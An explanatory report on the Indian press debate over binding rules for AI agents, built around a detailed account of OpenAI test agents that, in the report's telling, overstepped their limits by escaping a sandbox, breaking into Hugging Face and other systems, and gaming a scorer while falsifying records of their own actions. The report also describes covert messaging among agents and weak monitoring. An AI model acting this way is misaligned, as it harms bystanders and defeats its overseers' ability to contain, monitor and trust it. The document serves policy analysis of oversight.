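# The Indian press debate on AI agents and binding safety rules, September 2026

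## The September 2026 articles and the rules India already had

Within four days in September 2026, three Indian newspapers, the Free Press Journal, The New Indian Express and Business Standard, published articles on whether India needs binding rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. India's national policy, the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, sets out principles without legal force and leaves enforcement to existing laws and regulators. The writers asked whether that is enough once AI systems act on their own. They were reacting to several incidents over the summer, especially one in July, when AI systems being tested at the American company OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

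### Agents, frontier models, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human intervention. It acts directly, sometimes using a browser, an email account or a payment card, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it.

Anindya Dutta, a former banker, gives an everyday example in Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026). An Australian named Andrew asked an agent to book him into a morning gym class that was hard to get into, and it found a way to book several weeks ahead, much further than the gym meant to allow. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for that week's class, and he asked whether the same flaw could move him up. Although he had only asked whether it was possible, the agent moved him to third and irreversibly knocked the person ahead of him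 off the list. The story is second-hand and the stakes are tiny, but as in the larger cases, an agent with access to a live system took an action that nobody had ordered.

Specialists have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Amlan Mohanty, the lead writer of the government's guidelines, does not offer one in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Mohanty works instead from five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on the surroundings, and adaptability. An industry leader interviewed for the paper described the danger of multi-step action as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. That is a good approximation for short chains. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.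 With a 1% error rate, the chance is about 10% over ten steps and about 40% over fifty. A person can catch a mistake in a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted on the mistake by the time anyone sees it. One executive told Mohanty of agents that had wrongly deleted an entire production codebase.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses it in a product, service or internal process is its deployer. If an Indian bank builds a customer-service agent on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both, but Indian firms largely use models that foreign firms have trained.

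The sandbox that failed in July was a computing sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off, in which a developer trains or tests a model. Indian policy documents also use the phrase "regulatory sandbox", which means a trial scheme in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a company in return for evidence about what happened.

### The three articles

In *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, published in the Free Press Journal on 20 September, Patralekha Chatterjee (2026) argues against a fear she sees in India that too much talk of risk will slow innovation and make the country miss its chance to become an AI power. She considers safety "part of the infrastructure required for AI at scale" and argues that neglecting it may hold back adoption, since failures matter more as systems become more autonomous. She wants AI safety to get more attention and investment.

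On the same day, The New Indian Express ran *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece by B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi (2026). They think the public has been arguing about the wrong thing, whether the agents "went rogue" or only did what their training rewarded, and they find both views limited. They ask why so many agents were running in an environment too weak to hold them, and they look for the answer in the economics of the industry, where investors have put up capital on the promise of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The summary printed above the piece lists its demands for India: independent checks on systems, tiered access rules (access that varies by user according to risk and trust) and mandatory incident reporting.

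Shivani Shinde's news feature in Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), followed on 23 September. Shinde asks whether increasingly capable systems require binding oversight or whether industry standards and existing regulation are enough. The specialists she consults disagree. One wants a regulator able to delay the release of an unsafe model, while another would keep rules for models voluntary but make them binding for the organisations that deploy models in areas such as credit and hiring. Shinde adds that the question looks different from India, which mainly deploys other countries' models even as it builds its own.

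Chatterjee's column and the piece by Ravindran and Joshi are signed opinion, and Shinde's article is reporting. None is an editorial, so they don't amount to a position of the Indian press. Chatterjee, Ravindran and Joshi all believe India should be doing more.

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), according to their annex. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up the committee in July 2025, and Ravindran had also sat on the earlier sub-committee that wrote the first draft. He is therefore judging his own committee's work when he and Joshi call the guidelines "thoughtfully drawn up". They complain mostly about execution, saying that there is no "operational layer of experts" who measure, monitor and inspect as their day job. On incident reporting, though, their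 article goes further than the committee did. It calls for mandatory reporting, whereas ten months earlier the committee had proposed a national database to which organisations would be encouraged to report, without the threat of penalties.

### The India AI Governance Guidelines

MeitY published the guidelines on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Earlier, in March 2024, the government had issued an advisory, effective immediately, that told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it replaced that advisory after sharp criticism. Ravindran's sub-committee then produced a draft of the guidelines, which MeitY released for comment in January 2025. The July committee reviewed more than 2,500 submissions before writing the final text.

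The committee based the text on seven principles, which it called sutras. It adapted them from an August 2025 report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and banking regulator:

- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
- People First: humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems.
- Innovation over Restraint: governance should actively encourage adoption.
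- Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate.
- Accountability: responsibility should depend on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the due diligence expected of it.
- Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, to the extent technically feasible.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should be robust, and able to detect anomalies and give early warning of harm.

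The principle of Innovation over Restraint sets the document's tone, but the committee worded it as a tie-breaker: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Someone who thinks that agents have changed the risks could accept this principle and still argue that other things are no longer equal.

The committee argued against a separate AI law mainly on the grounds that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, the data protection act covers the use of personal data without consent, and the consumer protection act covers misleading claims about what an AI product can do. The committee also worried about burdensome regulation while the Indian industry is young. It preferred to have each sector's regulator govern what people do with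 AI, rather than regulate the underlying technology. That preference matters for the 2026 debate because a rule for frontier models would regulate the technology itself.

MeitY's committee illustrated the point about existing laws with a table of seven harms and the statutes that apply to each. The harms include sexually explicit AI-generated video of a child, market manipulation by algorithmic trading, and discrimination by recruitment software. In all seven, the law applies to something a person or company has done with AI, and none involves an agent taking a harmful step that nobody had asked for. The committee called the table illustrative, so Indian law may still cover such a case, but the examples suggest that the committee had other harms mainly in mind in 2025. Its glossary suggests the same. It has entries for agentic AI and for foundation models (large models trained for general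 tasks), but none for frontier models, developers or deployers, so a binding rule would first have to define whom it covers.

Still, the committee did not rule out binding rules. It wrote that a separate law was unnecessary "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". It said some voluntary measures could become mandatory as the industry matured, with sector regulators enforcing them. Its action plan lists new laws for emerging risks and capabilities as a long-term step, without a date. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". Advocates of binding oversight can therefore cite the guidelines in support if they can show that the assessment of risks has changed, and the summer's incidents are the obvious evidence.

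The government has since shown that it will make binding rules on AI when a harm seems pressing enough. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes amended rules, in force since 20 February 2026, that require online platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. The guidelines had called deepfakes a growing menace that needed immediate action, but treated autonomous agents as a matter for foresight.

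### The bodies the committee proposed

The committee wanted a small, permanent AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The government's existing IndiaAI Safety Institute would do technical work on testing and standards. The committee did not propose giving any of the three the power to fine a company or stop the release of a model. Those powers, where they exist, would stay with the ministries and sector regulators, such as the RBI in finance.

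In April 2026 the government set up the coordinating body, with "Economic" added to its name, as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), chaired by the electronics and IT minister. Its terms of reference, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, cover the tasks that the committee had suggested, including the study of emerging risks and gaps in the law. They also cover the effects of AI on jobs and the sorting of AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The committee had suggested seats for the RBI, the securities and telecom regulators, the competition commission and the data protection board, which are supposed to enforce the policy. As Nadkarni points out, the government left them all out.

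MeitY formed the expert committee the same month to advise the government. *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), a ministry memorandum dated 13 April, names the ministry's secretary as chair and Ravindran as a member, alongside representatives of three industry associations. Ravindran therefore had an official channel to the government when he and Joshi published their newspaper article in September.

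### Autonomous systems and loss of control

MeitY's committee anticipated part of the problem. It wrote that highly autonomous agents might require India to "rethink our current approaches to governance", and warned that AI systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that lead to a "disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, agents in OpenAI's test were leaving messages for one another in an environment that was supposed to be closed.

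Loss of control is one of six categories of risk in the guidelines. To guard against it, the committee suggested that a person be able to review or override a system's output at critical decision points, before it causes harm. Where a system runs too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. For critical sectors, it also suggested regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols. Most of the recommendations on risk use verbs like "encourage" and "guide", but the committee used "require" for human oversight and other safeguards, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. It did not say which decision points count as critical. The guidelines cannot impose the requirement, so a regulator would have to write it into rules.

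Official descriptions have sometimes made the guidelines sound stronger than they are. In a December 2025 press release, the Press Information Bureau (2025) said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But they are not binding, so only a statute or a regulator's rule can bar a company from deploying a system. The same press release leaves enforcement to the sector regulators.

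By March 2026 Mohanty, the guidelines' lead writer, was arguing that current frameworks would have to adapt to problems created by the features of agents, though he expected existing regulations to deal with the new risks in many cases. For frontier developers, he still proposed voluntary commitments, which an independent party would verify.

The harder problem is that human review, circuit breakers and audit trails in critical sectors are safeguards for deployers. A bank or a power company can install them around an agent it has deployed, and its regulator can check that it has. The July break-in began during a developer's own testing, before any deployer was involved, with the model's safeguards switched off so that the developer could measure its capabilities. It is hard to see which Indian sector regulator would have had a say in that testing.

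## The incidents the articles relied on

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of the incidents behind the Indian articles. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on it with a dated timeline and a post for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, an outside team published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

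The team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment beyond free use of its models. It studied the agents' behaviour almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The main source on those matters is OpenAI's own account of its failure.

### Training, May to early July

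In May and June OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release, including the one that later drove the attack. For many of the training tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

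On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. According to OpenAI's technical report, this happened during an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, and not during training. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and to the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI then investigated, found the administrator-level intrusion and rebuilt the server, which wiped the board. Even then, OpenAI says, the leaders handling the incident did not see what the communication between agents meant. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

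### The evaluation and the attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

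OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help, and others soon found it. About 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with fewer safeguards than the public version.

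Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They kept working because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. Some worked on altering the target programs or the scoring process, and others on falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, all of them apparently small trials.

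The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, 14 of them by OpenAI's count, and posted them to the board. Early the next day agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They then ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board abruptly stopped, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

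The incident also affected other organisations. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account at another company that OpenAI does not name. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the number of other services hacked at four.

To find out why the agents joined in, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their peers (an agent could have several motives). Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for answers online more than Wijk and colleagues do. Their explanation fits better with the agents already having the flags, though Wijk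 and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset on the grounds that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), although the group was breaking into a company at the time. Agents considered whether to alert a human in only three to six of some 1,300 transcripts, and none of those agents did.

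Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some had misled them. The message counts are more reliable than the account of motives, which depends more on the agents' judgement.

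### OpenAI's own computers, and the discovery

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces the opening of the company's disclosure, which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company first spotted the attack with AI-assisted detection and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

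On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over OpenAI's package server. From there they took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert more than two and a half hours earlier, and OpenAI began stopping the runs that evening (UTC).

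Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems.

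Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It has revised that monitoring since the incident, so the estimate does not apply to the July version.

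### The press accounts

Ravindran and Joshi gave the fullest account of the three September articles, and most of their numbers hold up.

| The New Indian Express | First-hand accounts | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six | First note on 12 May, internet access on 26 May, administrator rights on 26 June | Nearly right, but the second took about six and a half weeks and came in an evaluation, not in training |
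| OpenAI noticed them only when they crashed the server | A team saw the activity in late May, and a tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the outage on 4 July | Wrong |
| Nearly 900 puzzles, a fifth never solved | 898 tasks, 198 never solved | Right |
| About 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages, some 700 attackers | The same figures, but the 70,000 includes about 6,000 files | Right, slightly loose on messages |
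| Agents got into Hugging Face in around five days | Board started on 8 July, first commands on 11 July, lockout on 13 July | Loose: about three days to get in, five for the whole episode |
| Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure | OpenAI gives no such share, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the damage | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI needed about two months, plus Hugging Face's disclosure, for a full picture | First sighting in late May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July, full report on 26 August | Right for finding the link, too short for a full picture |
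| Agents later reached a research cluster and the monitoring tool's credentials | Both on 19 July | Right |

The mistake about when OpenAI noticed matters most because it suggests that the company needed better detection. OpenAI had at least two warnings before its server crashed, but the people who saw them did not stop the activity or make its importance clear to those who could have. Ravindran and Joshi also go too far in writing that no monitoring was left once the safeguards were off. Ordinary security monitoring was still running and produced the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, although nothing monitored the agents' reasoning.

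Business Standard covered the episode in one sentence, which wrongly described the message board as external. The main board was on OpenAI's own server, so OpenAI could have watched it or shut it down without anyone else's help. The error therefore makes the failure look smaller than it was. The newspaper also reported that agents had accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face but left out the intrusion that followed.

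Dutta wrote in the Indian publication Founding Fuel on 17 August, before the detailed reports appeared, that the boundary around the test had in effect been left open. OpenAI says instead that the restrictions were working and the agents got past them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Even so, OpenAI had connected the closed environment to a shared server that could reach the internet, so containment depended on that server being secure.

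### OpenAI's other cases, and Anthropic's

Business Standard also reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour in September. In some, models hid mistakes, obtained credentials without authorisation, or communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

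The rising total makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, at least at OpenAI. It does not mean that agents were getting worse through the autumn, since OpenAI was mostly publishing events from months earlier. It also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs it searched or what it chose to leave out.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations after the Hugging Face breach. According to Founding Fuel, it found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' live systems without permission. Fortune describes the three as unrelated to OpenAI's incident. They are important because they involve a second company and different models. They also came to light only because Anthropic checked, so the absence of reports from another developer isn't good evidence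 that its tests had no such incidents.

Dutta notes that a cybersecurity evaluation by Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, was central to the incidents at both companies. In such tests, evaluators ask an agent to break into something and often switch off the safeguards that would stop it. The tests are therefore likely to turn up unauthorised hacking, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents would do it in other work. Song told reporters she doubted that these were the year's only such incidents.

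### Ravindran and Joshi's diagnosis

Ravindran and Joshi complain that neither of the two popular explanations, "went rogue" and "only did what they were rewarded for", accounts for what they call "a vessel insufficient to contain it". They blame commercial pressure. They compare a developer that raises money on the promise of artificial general intelligence to someone who shows they can light a fire and then promises a star.

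The evidence from METR and Redwood supports the criticism of the "went rogue" explanation. The agents knew they were breaking the rules, organised themselves and carried on, but their projects stayed tied to the test they had been given. The investigators also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to getting past automated checks. An agent that abandoned its task to pursue its own goal would be a different and more alarming case.

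The reward explanation is better, but it fails if it means that the agents did whatever would raise their scores. The attack could not improve their results, because they already had flags that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. One agent wrote that a script it was about to leave running would be "altruistic", since the agent itself would never see the results.

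A better version of this explanation is that the models were following habits they had learned from earlier rewards, even when there was nothing to gain. OpenAI found evidence for this when it reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model. During that run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways, and some earned rewards for doing so. Serious unauthorised communication also rose. OpenAI thinks the habit began when it trained agents to work together using an approved tool, and that it persisted in settings without one. This account is plausible, but the outside investigators could not check it because they did not examine training.

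Neither version covers the enclosure, so Ravindran and Joshi are right that something is missing. It is much less certain that the missing factor is commercial pressure. OpenAI attributes the failure of containment to unknown software flaws, monitors that it had not extended to research tests, and poor escalation of early warnings. Some of its decisions suggest haste. Staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June, and testing resumed about a day after the rebuilt server came online. But the people making these decisions may equally have misunderstood what they were seeing. An investigator would need to know what staff were told about deadlines and costs to determine which explanation is right, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's decision-making.

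OpenAI's later actions give the theory some indirect support. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant cost and delay. Strong containment is evidently expensive, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to put it off. But tests can go wrong without a commercial motive. In July, an agent attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no investors.

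The case for outside inspection is the same whether the reason was money or misjudgement. Either way, an inspector with access to OpenAI's alerts in June could have asked why the evaluation was still running. Commercial pressure matters more to the choice between voluntary and binding rules. If competition pushes companies to skimp on containment, they will be most likely to break a voluntary promise to do better when keeping it costs the most.

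### Developers' tests and agents deployed in India

The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three cases happened in tests that American developers were running on their own models. They are strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents and can take weeks to understand what they are doing. They are much weaker evidence about how a customer-service agent at an Indian bank would behave. Such an agent would normally have the safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test and would work on tasks that do not involve hacking. Many of the agents at OpenAI could also use far more computing effort for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy.

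To measure how much the safeguards matter, OpenAI reran the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. It found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall by more than 99%. In another preliminary experiment, an automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. These are OpenAI's own results, from tests designed around a failure it already knew about, and they cover only one kind of misconduct. An agent can still do damage by mistake in ordinary use, and the deletion of the software company PocketOS's database is better evidence of that risk than the Hugging Face incident.

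Hugging Face was a bystander in the summer's incidents, as was the Australian Medicare data portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June. An Indian company with useful data or exposed credentials could be in the same position, even if it used no AI agents. Rules for Indian deployers would not prevent that, because the agents would belong to a developer abroad.

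## Whether to bind model developers or the organisations that use the models

Rules for the organisations that use the models would not cover tests that developers run themselves. Binding developers would mean regulating companies that are mostly foreign. The specialists who spoke to the Indian press in September disagreed about which problem is worse.

### Padmanabhuni's regulator and Mangalwedhe's two layers

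Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that frontier AI needs an independent regulator "with actual teeth". It could demand testing, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of an unsafe model. He thinks industry bodies can usefully agree on benchmarks and on standards for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), but that a body without legal powers ends up as a "coordination forum". He would leave lower-risk applications under voluntary standards and make the rules binding for high-risk uses and frontier models. Padmanabhuni is a testing specialist, and compulsory testing would bring his field a good deal of work.

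Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder and chief executive of TalentiFi-X, would keep the rules for models voluntary and bind the organisations that deploy them, particularly in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. His reason is that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He would change his position if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system deployed in India caused systemic harm in an area such as credit, health or critical infrastructure.

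Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe agree more than they seem to. Padmanabhuni would presumably also count lending as high-risk, so both would put binding duties on a bank that lets an agent decide on loans. They disagree about whether to regulate the foreign company that trained the model. Padmanabhuni would do so now, while Mangalwedhe would leave it alone for the time being.

Mangalwedhe's two conditions for changing course are the weakest part of his scheme. If binding rules for developers have to wait for systemic harm, they will come too late to prevent it, and a government can't recruit and train inspectors in the weeks after a disaster. Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026) reports that Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecom company, made the general point at a business forum in October, saying it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident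 before putting safeguards in place.

The condition about an Indian lab makes more sense as a point about enforcement than about danger, since a model trained in California can do as much damage in an Indian hospital as one trained in Bengaluru. The Indian government can send an inspector to an Indian lab but may have no way to send one to a foreign lab. On that reading, Mangalwedhe could accept everything Padmanabhuni believes about the risks and still think his regulator would be unable to enforce its orders.

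Binding deployers is practical partly because India's sector regulators already supervise many of them. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, describes draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems, which the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India published on 30 October. The draft is not a binding rule, but it shows a regulator addressing AI in its own sector without waiting for a general AI law. Binding deployers is harder in public services, where the deployer is often the government itself. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Otherwise, a welfare department could use a model to decide on benefits without the duties that a private lender using the same model would have.

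### Safety as a condition of adoption, and India as a victim

Chatterjee argues that neglecting safety may hold back adoption. A hospital or bank that has seen agents delete a competitor's records will hesitate to give its own agents access to anything important.

This prediction about customers could be wrong, because people often adopt risky products that are cheap and useful enough. Even if it is right, it doesn't directly show that the rules must be binding, because a company that expects unsafe products to sell badly already has a reason to make safe ones. The case for binding rules is stronger if customers can't tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Then a careful company gets little reward for its extra spending, and one careless company's accident damages trust in all of them. Buyers of AI agents are largely in this position, since they rarely see how the developer tested the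 underlying model.

Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, gave Chatterjee a more direct reason to look beyond Indian deployers. India may not be building frontier models, he said, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". He argued that a country that wants digital sovereignty, or control over its own digital affairs, also needs sovereignty over AI safety. He thought the next generation of rules must cover "what AI can autonomously do" as well as what it says.

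The summer's incidents support Mali's first point, since the agents attacked bystanders. His second point helps less in deciding whom to bind. A developer's training influences what an agent will try to do, and a deployer decides what the agent is able to do by giving it tools, passwords and spending limits. Someone who wants to regulate autonomous action therefore has a reason to regulate both.

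Chatterjee also cites a warning from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, that people could use advanced AI for cyberattacks, fraud and interference in elections. Controls on who may use a model can reduce such deliberate misuse, but they do not stop an authorised agent from taking a harmful step on its own, which is what worries Chatterjee and Mali.

### The case against binding developers

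Mangalwedhe's main objection to a blanket AI law is that it would burden start-ups and global capability centres, the offices that multinational companies run in India to do technology and other work for the whole group. Both use foreign models or build around them. Under a badly drafted law, a start-up that further trains a foreign model on Hindi legal documents might count as a developer and have to answer for training data it has never seen. A capability centre that builds an agent for its parent company's staff in Germany might have to satisfy both Indian and European rules for a product that nobody in India uses. A company with ten employees cannot hire a compliance department to handle these demands, as a large American developer can.

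Good drafting would remove much of that cost. The European Union (EU), for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, far more than a typical start-up could afford. An Indian law with a similar threshold would leave nearly all Indian companies outside the rules for frontier developers. However, a threshold would not protect start-ups from delays. If the Indian regulator held back a foreign model for three months, Indian start-ups would spend those months competing against foreign companies that already had it.

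Business Standard reports that the government sees no reason to slow India's AI work, because that work focuses on applications and on models tailored to people's needs. This is a strong argument against an Indian pause. If the danger comes from the most capable models, and India isn't training them, slowing Indian work on crop advice or translation makes nobody safer. But the argument doesn't answer Padmanabhuni's, because he isn't asking for a pause on such work and would leave low-risk uses under voluntary standards.

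Officials had begun to talk about obligations. In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said India needed "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", but that these should not stifle innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). In October the minister promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, The New Indian Express reported in *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

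A regulator could adopt an industry standard and make it compulsory, so the remaining argument, that industry can write better standards than a ministry can, is not by itself a reason to keep standards voluntary. Developers know their own models, and they can revise a standard in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years. They also have existing work to build on. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. A regulator without technical staff might well write a worse one.

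### The American accord and the October response

The most prominent attempt at industry self-regulation came six days after Business Standard's article. On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. Its text fills a single page, with another for the signatures. In it the signatories state their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They call for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

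1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
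4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord imposes no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as settled.

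The original had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

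In principle, the four layers suit the failure at OpenAI quite well. Staff there saw the warnings in May and June but did not stop the agents, and a board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have asked why. But the company still chooses what to do with the answer. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the information but lacked somebody who could overrule its management. A determined board could do that, but an auditor hired by the company can only report what it finds.

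The list of signatories is also incomplete. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Stan also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. No Chinese developer signed, although Indian companies can use Chinese models too.

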